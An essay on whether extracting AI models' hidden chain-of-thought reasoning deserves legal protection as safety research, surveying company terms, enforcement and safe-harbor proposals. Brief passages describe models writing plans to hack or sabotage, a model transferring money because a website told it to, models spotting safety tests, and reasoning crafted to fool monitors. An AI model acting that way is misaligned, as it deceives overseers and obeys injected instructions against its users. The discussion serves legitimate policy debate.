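# Should probing AI models' hidden reasoning be protected as good-faith research?

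## Hidden reasoning and the ways of probing it

Hidden reasoning is text that an AI model writes while working on a task and that the company running the model keeps from the user. The main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all produce it. A user who asks one of them to find a bug in a program sees the answer, and perhaps a short account of how the model reached it, but not the full reasoning, which can run to many pages. Safety researchers want to read this reasoning because it sometimes contains open statements of deception or recklessness that the answer leaves out. Rival companies want it because it helps them train a copy of the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) call this text "protected reasoning" and ban users from trying to extract it by getting around safeguards. People disagree about whether researchers who break this rule for the sake of safety deserve protection.

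### How a model reasons in text

A language model generates text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, the model runs all the text so far through a stack of layers, then adds the new token to the end and repeats the process. In 2022, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that placing the words "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised scores on math benchmarks by as much as 340%, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council. The resulting step-by-step text is called a chain of thought.

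Reasoning models are trained to use this trick. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model many problems, scores its final answers, and adjusts it so that whatever tends to precede a good answer becomes more likely. The simplest form of this training does not grade the chain of thought, so the text can be rambling, rude or alarming as long as the final answer is right.

Safety researchers value a model's hidden reasoning largely because it may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with about forty authors, many from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training pushes a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, but it puts no such direct pressure on the reasoning.

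The design of the models also gives a reason to expect their reasoning to appear in the chain of thought. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves through the layers in one direction only. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before does not fit into a single pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in on the next pass. The chain of thought therefore serves as its working memory. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use this memory in ordinary language that a person can follow. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even when they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues put less weight on this habit because training can change it, while the limit on a single pass is fixed by the design.

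A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads this text and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that this can work. Some models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before doing roughly that, and another wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. Someone who saw only the transfer, without the reasoning, might well assume that the user had asked for it. The reasoning can also show that a model has recognized a safety test as a test, in which case its good behavior there may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

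The text may still leave out some of a model's reasoning, and more capable models may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning on purpose. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, therefore treats monitoring as one layer of defense among several.

The case for monitoring hidden reasoning does not extend to publishing it. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend for or against showing the text to users, and the Frontier Model Forum refrains from recommending public disclosure. Both worry that an audience would push developers to train the reasoning to look nice, which would make it unreliable as evidence. The argument so far establishes that someone should read this text, but leaves open whether people outside the company should.

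### What users see instead

OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported results on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high school mathematics students in the United States. With a single attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% on average, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI also said that it would not show users the raw chain of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its own wish to monitor the text. It acknowledged that this decision had disadvantages and offered a model-written summary instead.

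Programmers who used o1 through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, could not see the reasoning tokens but were still billed for them. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

Some companies chose not to withhold their models' reasoning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed users the whole chain of thought of its R1 model. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reported in June 2025 that the feature was popular and had put pressure on Western companies to show more of their models' reasoning. It also credited Anthropic with showing the full text. But by that October, Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Extended thinking*, described the Claude 4 models as returning a summary of their reasoning, with somewhat fuller detail in the first few lines. Most of Anthropic's newer models now return an empty field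 by default.

As of late 2026, the three companies treat hidden reasoning in much the same way. OpenAI's API does not show the raw text. It reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and OpenAI charges the same rate for them as for ordinary output. Programmers can request a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization.

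According to Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A programmer who asks for the reasoning gets a summary written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning.

Google's *Gemini thinking* describes optional summaries too, along with a count of "thought tokens" and pricing based on the full reasoning rather than the summary. In one example in Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a model uses 886 tokens of reasoning to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, out of 1,525 for the whole exchange. Google Cloud also says there that users of its Agent Studio console can inspect "the full thinking process", but later describes the panel as containing summarized steps.

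All three companies also return the reasoning, or a representation of it, in encrypted form. They do this because a model keeps no memory of its own between requests. A programmer's software often resends the whole conversation each time, and the encrypted block lets the company's servers continue the earlier reasoning from where it stopped. Anthropic describes its version as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. A customer may therefore have paid for the complete text and have it on their own computer, but be unable to read it.

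The companies guard these blocks. OpenAI, for instance, discards a block that reappears under a different organization's account. It describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

### Terms

An access control is a technical measure, such as a password, that limits who can reach a system or a piece of information. For hidden reasoning, the clearest candidates are the encryption and the checks on where a block comes from. A model's refusal to repeat its reasoning on request might also count, though it seems a less natural fit because a refusal is just more text from the model. Circumvention means getting past an access control without the permission of whoever set it.

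Probing is any attempt by an outsider to learn about hidden reasoning, including simply asking. Extraction is much narrower and means obtaining the withheld text itself, despite a safeguard meant to prevent that. A rule can therefore prohibit extraction while allowing other kinds of probing.

Good-faith research is, roughly, testing that aims to find and fix flaws and takes care to avoid harm. The usual starting point is a definition that the US Department of Justice wrote for computer security in 2022. Under that definition, the researcher's only purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must also work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

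In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) extend this definition to cover any unwanted behavior in an AI system that a company's usage policy would normally forbid people to draw out. This matters because a model that plans to deceive its user is a safety problem but not obviously a security flaw, so a researcher looking for such plans might fall outside the original wording. Even in ordinary security work, the line between good and bad faith is not always clear. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, gives extortion as a clear example of bad faith in its *Safe Harbor* and advises researchers to ask first when their plans are borderline.

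A legal safe harbor is a promise or a law that shields researchers from legal claims if they meet stated conditions. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers a typical safe harbor to people who report flaws through its reward program. It promises not to sue, press for criminal charges or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of the program's policy. This promise binds only GitHub. Prosecutors can make their own promises. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the Justice Department announced it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

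Under a technical safe harbor, a company commits not to suspend or block the accounts of researchers who meet its conditions. Researchers can study a closed model only through an account, so a company could keep a promise not to sue and still end the research by suspending the account. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal, and they ask AI developers to offer both legal and technical protection.

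Developers were slow to take this up. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer had comprehensive protections for outside evaluation. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research that companies can adopt.

### Four cases

"Probing hidden reasoning" covers activities with very little in common, and arguments about it go wrong when one side is thinking of a curious user and the other of a competitor. Four standard cases help distinguish these activities.

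In case A, a user asks a model to explain its reasoning, which is a very ordinary use of a chatbot. The reply is new text, written for the user under the same pressure to look helpful as any other answer, and it may not match the model's earlier hidden reasoning. Even this request may trigger a safeguard. Anthropic warns that on several recent models, a request that tries to draw the internal reasoning into the answer might be refused, and the system labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction". The company directs programmers to the summaries instead.

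In case B, a researcher studies the model from outside, using what the provider already releases or cannot avoid revealing: the summaries, the length of the reasoning and the time the model takes. Such a study might find that a model reasons for much longer when a question looks like a test, but it could not show what the model wrote during that time. The researcher does not bypass any protection, but has to trust the summaries because checking them requires the original reasoning.

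In case C, a researcher gets past a safeguard and reads the withheld reasoning from their own sessions. The researcher checks it for deception, reports the findings and deletes the text. The report would normally follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom in computer security of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. These details limit harm, because the researcher's own sessions expose no other customer's data and nobody can later train a model on the deleted text.

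Real projects will probably be less clear-cut than this. Other scientists can't check a researcher's findings if all the extracted reasoning has been deleted, but publishing long extracts as proof also makes them available to the developer's competitors.

In case D, a company does the same thing in bulk to train a rival model. This is distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as a cheap and efficient way to pass skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Developers routinely distill their own models. Distillation becomes adversarial when a company does it to someone else's model without permission.

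Cases C and D both begin with someone getting past the safeguard, and at that moment the provider may have no way to tell them apart. They differ in how much text the person takes, why they want it and what happens to it afterwards, and two of those three become known only later, if at all.

The researcher in case C could face a criminal charge, a lawsuit from the provider or the loss of an account, and protection against one of these does not cover the others. Protection could also come with conditions, such as a cap on the amount of text, a duty to report or prior approval. Which of the four cases deserve protection, from whom, and on what conditions?

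## What AI companies' terms forbid

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts a contract. Individual ChatGPT users accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), while businesses and programmers accept a separate Services Agreement. Both require customers to follow the Usage Policies, so breaking those policies also breaks the contract. The company can then close the account or, as Longpre and colleagues point out, take legal action, though whether a breach of terms is also unlawful is a separate question.

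The clauses that matter for people who probe hidden reasoning ban reverse engineering, extracting reasoning, bypassing safeguards, and using a model's output to build a competing model.

### OpenAI's ban on extracting reasoning

OpenAI's Usage Policies, which took effect on November 20, 2026, forbid attempts to "extract protected reasoning through unauthorized access, reverse engineering, or circumvention of safeguards", so even a failed attempt breaks the rule. But the rule covers only those three methods, so a user who reads reasoning that turns up in an ordinary answer has not clearly broken it. OpenAI does not define "protected reasoning" or explain what counts as a safeguard, so it is unclear whether a model's refusal to discuss its reasoning is one.

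The ban is in a part of the policy about training models. OpenAI's stated concern is that a model trained on its outputs can gain capabilities without the safeguards that should come with them. Most of that part forbids customers from using OpenAI's models to write training data, score answers or select training tasks for a substitute model. But the ban on extracting reasoning isn't limited to those uses, so a researcher who extracts reasoning only to read it breaks the rule just as a competitor does.

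In the same part, OpenAI allows research, model evaluation and benchmarking "within these boundaries". But an earlier list of forbidden uses, which also includes terrorism and weapons development, bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without explaining either. Unsolicited safety testing could mean testing OpenAI's models without an invitation. It could also mean using them to test somebody else's system uninvited, since the same list bans breaking into other people's systems. If it means the first, OpenAI appears to allow model evaluation in one place and forbid much of it in another.

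OpenAI can make case-by-case exceptions to its policy for "specific partners". It considers who the partner is, what they propose to do, and what safeguards and commitments they offer. An exception covers only the approved partner and use. The policy's only worked example covers national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and the policy does not describe how an independent safety researcher would apply.

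### Which rules are new

The bans on reverse engineering and competing models are older than hidden reasoning. OpenAI (2023) already had both in its terms that March, a year and a half before it released o1. Customers could not try to discover the "underlying components" of its models or use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. By August, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also banned "model extraction or stealing attacks", which reconstruct all or part of a model by sending it many queries. These rules protected the model, and their drafters had no need in 2023 to consider a separate text that the model produced and the company withheld.

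OpenAI has banned unsolicited safety testing and circumventing safeguards since at least October 29, 2025, when a policy containing both bans in their current wording took effect. That policy did not cover protected reasoning or training other models. OpenAI added the reasoning clause in the next revision, published on October 21, 2026. The changelog describes that revision as a clarification of the limits on training other models and does not mention reasoning.

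An earlier set of OpenAI's rules, reproduced on the website of the AI service WiredWhite, prohibited circumventing safeguards unless this was "supported by OpenAI" or was part of research that followed the company's *Sharing & publication policy*. That policy's conditions were mostly about what people posted. They had to review each output by hand, put their own name to it and label it as AI-generated. A researcher who got past a safeguard could therefore cite the research exception without asking permission first. By October 2025 the Usage Policies no longer included that exception, so a researcher now needs OpenAI's approval.

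### How other companies' terms compare

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, using documents collected in November 2025. They copied out each clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, and checked whether the other four companies had an equivalent. They then added any clause that another company had and Anthropic lacked. Google's rules were hard to assemble because several overlapping documents govern its Gemini models.

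All five companies' terms prohibited abuse of their platforms, which often included bypassing a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that these terms would prohibit studies of how easily guardrails fail, even though this important work needs to be done by people outside the companies. They proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

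Their published overview groups most clauses by type of harm, such as weapons or fraud. It has no category for reverse engineering, competing models or hidden reasoning, so it doesn't show how xAI and DeepSeek treat three of the four kinds of clause that matter here. It does show that DeepSeek, like Anthropic and OpenAI, banned users from compromising computer systems, and that xAI and Google had no equivalent category. The comparison also predates OpenAI's reasoning clause.

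Google has since revised its main terms for programmers, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which supplement its general terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, and Claude app users also accept the company's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

| Kind of clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Bans attempts to discover "underlying components" | Bans it for users of the Claude app | Bans reverse engineering, extracting or replicating "any component" of the API services |
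| Extracting reasoning | Bans it by three named methods | Has no clause naming reasoning among its rules for all users | Has no clause naming reasoning in its additional API terms |
| Bypassing safeguards | Bans it, with case-by-case exceptions | Bans it without prior authorization | Bans bypassing the features that block harmful content |
| Building other models | Bans using output for substitutes for OpenAI's models | Bans using output to train an AI model without prior authorization | Bans using the API to develop competing models |

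Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) banned extracting "the underlying models", such as the numerical weights that make up a model. By March 2026 the ban covered any component of the service, including the underlying data. Hidden reasoning could count as a component, but it could equally count as output, since the model writes it afresh for each request. If it is output, a ban on extracting components would not cover it. OpenAI's older reverse-engineering clause has the same weakness, which may be one reason the company wrote a rule that explicitly mentions reasoning.

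Anthropic's consumer terms ban reducing its services "to human-readable form". The phrase comes from software, where reverse engineering often means turning a compiled program back into code that a person can follow, and it would also fairly describe decrypting a block of hidden reasoning. But the encrypted blocks go to programmers, who accept a different contract. A privacy rule in Anthropic's Usage Policy might also apply. It forbids users to solicit or gain access without permission to private information, including "confidential or proprietary data", but it is doubtful that a privacy rule covers a company's own model reasoning.

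Companies differ in how they restrict training models on their outputs, which affects safety research. A researcher might, for example, want to train a small model to flag deceptive answers, using a large model's outputs as examples. Anthropic requires prior authorization for using outputs to train any AI model, even one that does not compete with Claude. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement let customers train models that classify or organize data, provided they did not distribute or sell them. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's current Usage Policies still refer to a "Permitted Exception" in the agreement.

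### The four cases under these terms

Case D, in which a company extracts reasoning in bulk to train a rival model, breaks several of each of the three companies' terms. The bans on building rival models also cover ordinary answers, so a competitor that trained on those would break the terms even if it extracted no hidden reasoning. OpenAI's training restrictions also apply to people who prepare the data for someone else, and to evaluation outputs later supplied as training material.

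OpenAI's reasoning clause and its ban on circumventing safeguards both forbid case C, where a safety researcher extracts the reasoning from their own sessions. Its ban on unsolicited safety testing may forbid it too. Anthropic's ban on bypassing guardrails would cover it unless the researcher had permission. Whether Google's terms forbid it depends more on the method. Google's additional API terms protect the features that block harmful content, which don't include the encryption of reasoning. But its general terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, ban bypassing its "systems or protective measures" more broadly. They also ban jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model breaks its own rules) and "adversarial prompting", except in Google's own safety and bug testing programs.

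These bans apply whatever the researcher does with the text afterwards. Deleting it and reporting the flaw privately may persuade a company to be lenient, but the researcher has still breached the terms.

Case B is harder to classify. Comparing summaries, token counts and response times looks like the model evaluation that OpenAI expressly allows. It might also be unsolicited safety testing, particularly if the study aims to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. At a stretch, it could be reverse engineering, because the researcher tries to infer how a system works from its outward behavior.

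How the researcher collects the data also matters. Such a study might need thousands of timed requests. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid extracting data or output automatically, and Anthropic's generally forbid automated access to its consumer services except through an API key. A researcher who runs a script against the chat website may therefore break a rule unrelated to reasoning, while the same study through the API would not. Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". Read literally, that could cover a study that is accurate but embarrasses the company.

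In case A, a user asks the model to explain its reasoning. None of the three methods in OpenAI's clause describes an ordinary question. The clause is harder to apply if the model refuses and the user rephrases the request, which might be natural curiosity or an effort to get around a safeguard. The wording gives no way to tell which. Anthropic is somewhat more reassuring, as it tells users that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. That should include the refusals its system labels "reasoning_extraction", although the policy does not mention them by name.

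### How companies have enforced the rules

OpenAI has at times enforced its terms more strictly than they are worded. Within days of releasing o1 in September 2024, it began emailing warnings to people who had probed the model's reasoning. Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica that month that some users received warnings after using the phrase "reasoning trace", and others after merely asking about the model's reasoning. In the email, OpenAI accused them of trying to circumvent safeguards, told them to stop and warned that they could lose access to the model.

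Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's reward programs for flaws in generative AI, was among those who received the warning, and he complained that it got in the way of safety testing. He had been trying to jailbreak the model, which is much closer to case C than to case A. Reports from users who were warned after asking a plain question are better evidence that OpenAI's detection covered case A, though those users may not have known which of their messages triggered the warning.

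The email's wording was similar to that of the safeguards rule WiredWhite copied, which has an exception for research. An automated filter could detect a suspicious phrase, but it was unlikely to determine whether the user intended to publish a study.

A business customer later had a similar problem with Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. In *Enabling Reasoning Steps Feature in Compliance with AUP*, an undated GitHub discussion, Messatsu92 described a notice from Microsoft's support team about "distillation violations". The customer's company had built an internal chatbot that displayed reasoning steps so that staff in regulated work could see why it reached a conclusion. According to Messatsu92, Microsoft treated prompts such as "explain your reasoning" and "show me your thought process" as violations, and the company turned the feature off.

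The same customer reported that Microsoft also flagged "think step by step". Adding this phrase had been standard advice for getting better answers from a model since 2022, so plenty of business software probably still contains it. Someone whose role is unclear replied to the post, saying that customers were free to display the official summaries. This person added that the flagged prompts were unnecessary with a reasoning model and looked like attempts to reach the internal text. One customer's description of a notice can't show how many others Microsoft warned. It suggests, however, that a request can count as suspected distillation even when the customer only wants an explanation, which is case A in a business setting.

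The companies' accounts of enforcement help explain such mistakes. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes using automated classifiers and reasoning models to look for violations, with people reviewing some of the flagged material. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also describes a mix of automated systems and human review, and it lists prompt injection (inserting instructions that override a model's own) as an example of getting around safety protections. Penalties range from a warning to loss of the account. OpenAI considers how serious the violation was and whether the user has a history of violations.

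Researchers cannot avoid the rules by going through an intermediary. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single interface. Its *Red Teaming* requires prior approval for adversarial testing because most providers' terms do not support it, and warns that unapproved testing may lead to bans from those providers. OpenAI now also requires such intermediaries to obtain its approval.

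Enforcement is also uneven across the industry. Davidson and colleagues report that in late 2025 and early 2026, users were asking xAI's Grok to produce sexualized images of women and children. The images of children breached xAI's own terms, but the researchers had seen no effective response by the time they wrote. A company's terms are therefore a poor guide to how it will treat any particular user.

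### What users can appeal

Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that some suspended researchers had no chance to appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic now both let users appeal. A user who loses access can email OpenAI or contact its support team, and the company says it will reverse its decision if the appeal succeeds. It says only that it "may" tell the user the reasons for the penalty, and it reserves the right to act against people who misuse the complaints process. Anthropic directs users of the Claude app to a support page that explains how to appeal a suspension or termination.

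OpenAI invites appeals from people who think it has made a mistake. This helps the user in case A, whose question set off a filter, and perhaps the researcher in case B. It helps the researcher in case C much less, because that researcher did get past a safeguard and can argue only that they had a good reason. OpenAI's published appeals process does not list safety research as a ground for reversing a penalty.

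OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement gave business customers somewhat firmer promises. OpenAI agreed to make reasonable efforts to warn them before suspending service, although it could skip the warning when necessary. But while the agreement barred most claims for lost profits by either side, it allowed them against customers who broke its restrictions on reverse engineering, bypassing safeguards or building competing models.

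If an appeal fails, a ChatGPT user in the United States must generally take the dispute to private arbitration, unless they opted out within 30 days of opening the account. OpenAI can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. Where the law allows, OpenAI's terms limit what a user can recover to $100 or the amount they paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A researcher who had to abandon a study might therefore win the dispute and recover only the price of a subscription.

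## The case for a legal right to probe

Some researchers want protection that does not depend on a company's leniency, because they think a company shouldn't decide who may look for faults in its own product. Most of their arguments come from the safe-harbor proposal that Longpre and 22 colleagues published in March 2024, six months before OpenAI released o1. The proposal addresses red teaming in general, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, and does not discuss hidden reasoning. It therefore needs some extension to cover case C, the safety researcher who extracts reasoning from their own sessions.

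### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each company gave researchers special access, rewarded people who reported security flaws, promised not to sue them, explained how it enforced its rules and let users appeal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the new scope ambiguous.

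They asked companies for two commitments. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, waive any of its terms that forbid the work, and give up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. They also recommended that governments offer their own protections where appropriate, because the companies' commitments would not bind prosecutors.

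Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and it could not restrict a study on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It is hard to tell a researcher from an attacker while suspicious requests are still coming in, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance, giving their names, affiliations, API key, research aims and any forbidden topics they expect to cover. When a filter flags an account, the company looks for a matching registration. It can suspend the account if there is none; otherwise, it checks whether the violations fit the plan and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. A researcher who still loses access can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of, say, 30 days.

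Under the proposed legal safe harbor, good faith would be judged after the fact. Researchers would not need to ask permission first, but they would have to be able to justify their work in court later. The idea comes from a 2022 proposal for research on social media platforms, which based protection on how people behave rather than who they are. Anyone who ignored the disclosure rules, or whose research was illegal anyway, would lose the protection, so the safe harbor's proponents conclude that malicious users would have no more freedom than before. They consider it essential that the company not be the only judge of good faith.

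### From a promise to a right

These commitments were voluntary, and the authors' open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, also asked for voluntary commitments. The letter contrasted AI safety research with ordinary security research, which already had company safe harbors, settled norms for reporting flaws and some Justice Department protection.

Some of the authors soon turned to lawmakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that multiple companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. It asked Congress to build on the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, whose safe harbor covered social media research but probably left out the main AI platforms. In February 2025, a Stanford HAI brief by six of the original authors recommended that policymakers mandate safe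 harbors if companies did not adopt them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) again made the case for outside scrutiny.

One kind of mandate would only stop companies from suing researchers. Another would stop them from suspending researchers' accounts, which goes further because it makes a company keep serving a customer it wants to drop. A researcher in case C would probably need both protections.

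The argument for extending such a right to hidden reasoning has five premises. Work by Longpre and colleagues supports all but the second, which is specific to hidden reasoning.

### Premise 1: Outsiders find flaws that companies miss

Outside researchers have a good record of finding flaws in ordinary model behavior. Longpre and colleagues list many that outsiders found after a model's release. Some researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages for which little training data exists. Others removed a model's safety training without being detected, using companies' own fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model further. Companies' safety teams may be too small and too alike to anticipate how people around the world will use their products.

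None of these discoveries required access to hidden reasoning, though. A company can run monitors over the reasoning behind millions of conversations, while the researcher in case C sees only the reasoning from their own. It is unlikely that the researcher usually notices more than the company does.

Proponents can reply that the company may not disclose what it notices. Stanford HAI complains that developers advertise their internal testing without releasing evaluations that others can reproduce. An outsider who reads even a few hundred pieces of reasoning could check whether a company's public claims are accurate. This is a better argument for access than the claim about missed flaws, but a different one, because it depends on companies' incentives to report and much less on outsiders' skill.

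### Premise 2: Hidden reasoning holds evidence found nowhere else

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives this premise some support. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives hidden chains of thought as an example of something that matters for assessing serious risks and that third parties cannot see. Korbak and colleagues' examples of models that wrote down their plans to misbehave also give the premise some support.

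A skeptic could answer that researchers can already study deception in models whose reasoning is open, such as DeepSeek's R1, without breaking anyone's terms. The reasoning text may also leave out what matters most. Proponents can fairly reply that a finding about R1 doesn't establish whether a particular OpenAI model deceives its users, and that incomplete evidence can still be useful.

Even so, "nowhere else" is probably too strong, since summaries and a model's actions reveal some of the same things. It would be fairly easy to test the premise by giving one group of reviewers the full reasoning and another only the summaries and answers, then comparing how many problems each group catches. But for a closed model, only the company and people it gives access to can run that test.

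### Premise 3: The terms deter people from looking

Longpre et al. base this factual claim on their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. They admit that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people who never started such research. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and a critic could cite the many published jailbreaks as a sign that researchers carry on regardless.

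Klyman and colleagues reply that much of the published work comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they test, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. This is plausible, but it is testimony, not a measurement of how much researchers are deterred.

A legal right to probe would not decrypt a model's hidden reasoning, and encryption may stop far more people than the contract does. The right would help only those who can find a weakness in the safeguards, or who would try if it didn't endanger their accounts.

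### Premise 4: Company permission is selective

OpenAI grants exceptions only to partners it approves. Longpre and colleagues found that researcher access programs were also hard to get into. Applicants without contacts might get no reply, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped. Longpre and colleagues compare this to a company choosing its own auditor, a well-known conflict of interest. In one case they cite, an artist's tests showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account.

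Companies can fairly say that someone has to decide who may probe hidden reasoning. That reasoning is valuable to competitors, so a company may turn down a researcher it doesn't know for reasons unrelated to silencing criticism.

Researchers would still need approval under the proposal, but it would come from universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers computing power and other tools. Each institution would approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse. The proposal acknowledges that this would work badly if companies accepted only a few institutions or shut out critical ones.

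Companies could help to show how selective they are by publishing how many applicants they reject and why. That data would not settle whether a company ought to choose its own examiners, which is a question of values.

### Premise 5: Conditions can keep abusers out

This premise is a prediction about how a rule would work, and it is less certain for hidden reasoning than for ordinary red teaming. A competitor could pose as a researcher, extract reasoning in bulk and finish training a rival model long before a court considered its motives. If the competitor were abroad, the court might have little power over it. The companies take this threat seriously enough to cooperate on it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect adversarial distillation.

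Klyman and colleagues argue that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. This argument is reasonable for jailbreaks, which a company can try to fix once somebody reports them. It is weaker for distillation, because the competitor wants the text itself and keeps it after the company repairs the safeguard.

Advance registration is a better answer. A law could protect only registered researchers who extract a limited amount of text, so a company copying in bulk would get no protection, whatever it said about its motives. But registration gives up part of the original idea of protecting people for how they behave. In the 2024 sketch, a company first checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, and a skilled amateur would fail that check.

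The proposal's conditions cause another problem. Researchers must not intentionally access "data belonging to others, including confidential data", and if they come across any, they must stop testing, report it and delete their copies. A company would surely call its model's hidden reasoning confidential. On that reading, the researcher in case C would break the rules of the safe harbor by doing what they wanted it to protect. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a tension between wider access and companies' intellectual property, but leave it to future work. A law meant to cover case C would have to explicitly allow researchers to read the reasoning from their own sessions.

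Evidence could in principle support all five premises without establishing a right. Someone would still have to decide how much commercial secrecy to give up for better scrutiny, and the answer could reasonably depend on whether probing reveals a few hundred pieces of reasoning or a few million.

### What governments have done

The European Union has come closest to adopting the proposal. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code, published that July, as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and, "if available", those models' chains of thought. They can skip this for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

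Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. This closely resembles the two safe harbors of 2024, and it comes with five conditions. As artificialintelligenceact.eu sets them out, evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- intentionally misuse sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law
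- deliberately use their access to do things that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- depart from the company's published disclosure procedure, which normally cannot hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

The condition about confidential data mentions only users' data, so it avoids the problem in the 2024 draft. But the promise covers evaluators the company selected under its own published criteria. They would have little need to extract reasoning, because the company would already have given it to them. The promise does not cover the researcher in case C, whom nobody invited.

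The code sets similar requirements for evaluations under its appendices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators in these evaluations can be given access to chains of thought and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

In the United States, the idea has won recommendations but little legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised the state on regulating the most advanced models, called for safe harbors "analogous to those afforded to third-party cybersecurity testers" (quoted in Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). The endorsement was not entirely independent, because Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang also helped write the 2024 proposal.

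State legislators did not follow the advice. The group disclose.io, which promotes protections for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of them had become law by August 24, 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The group was mainly concerned with people who use AI to test other systems, and found no safe harbor for them. It also noted that the bills' good-faith clauses cover only developers' statements and employees who report wrongdoing, not independent testing.

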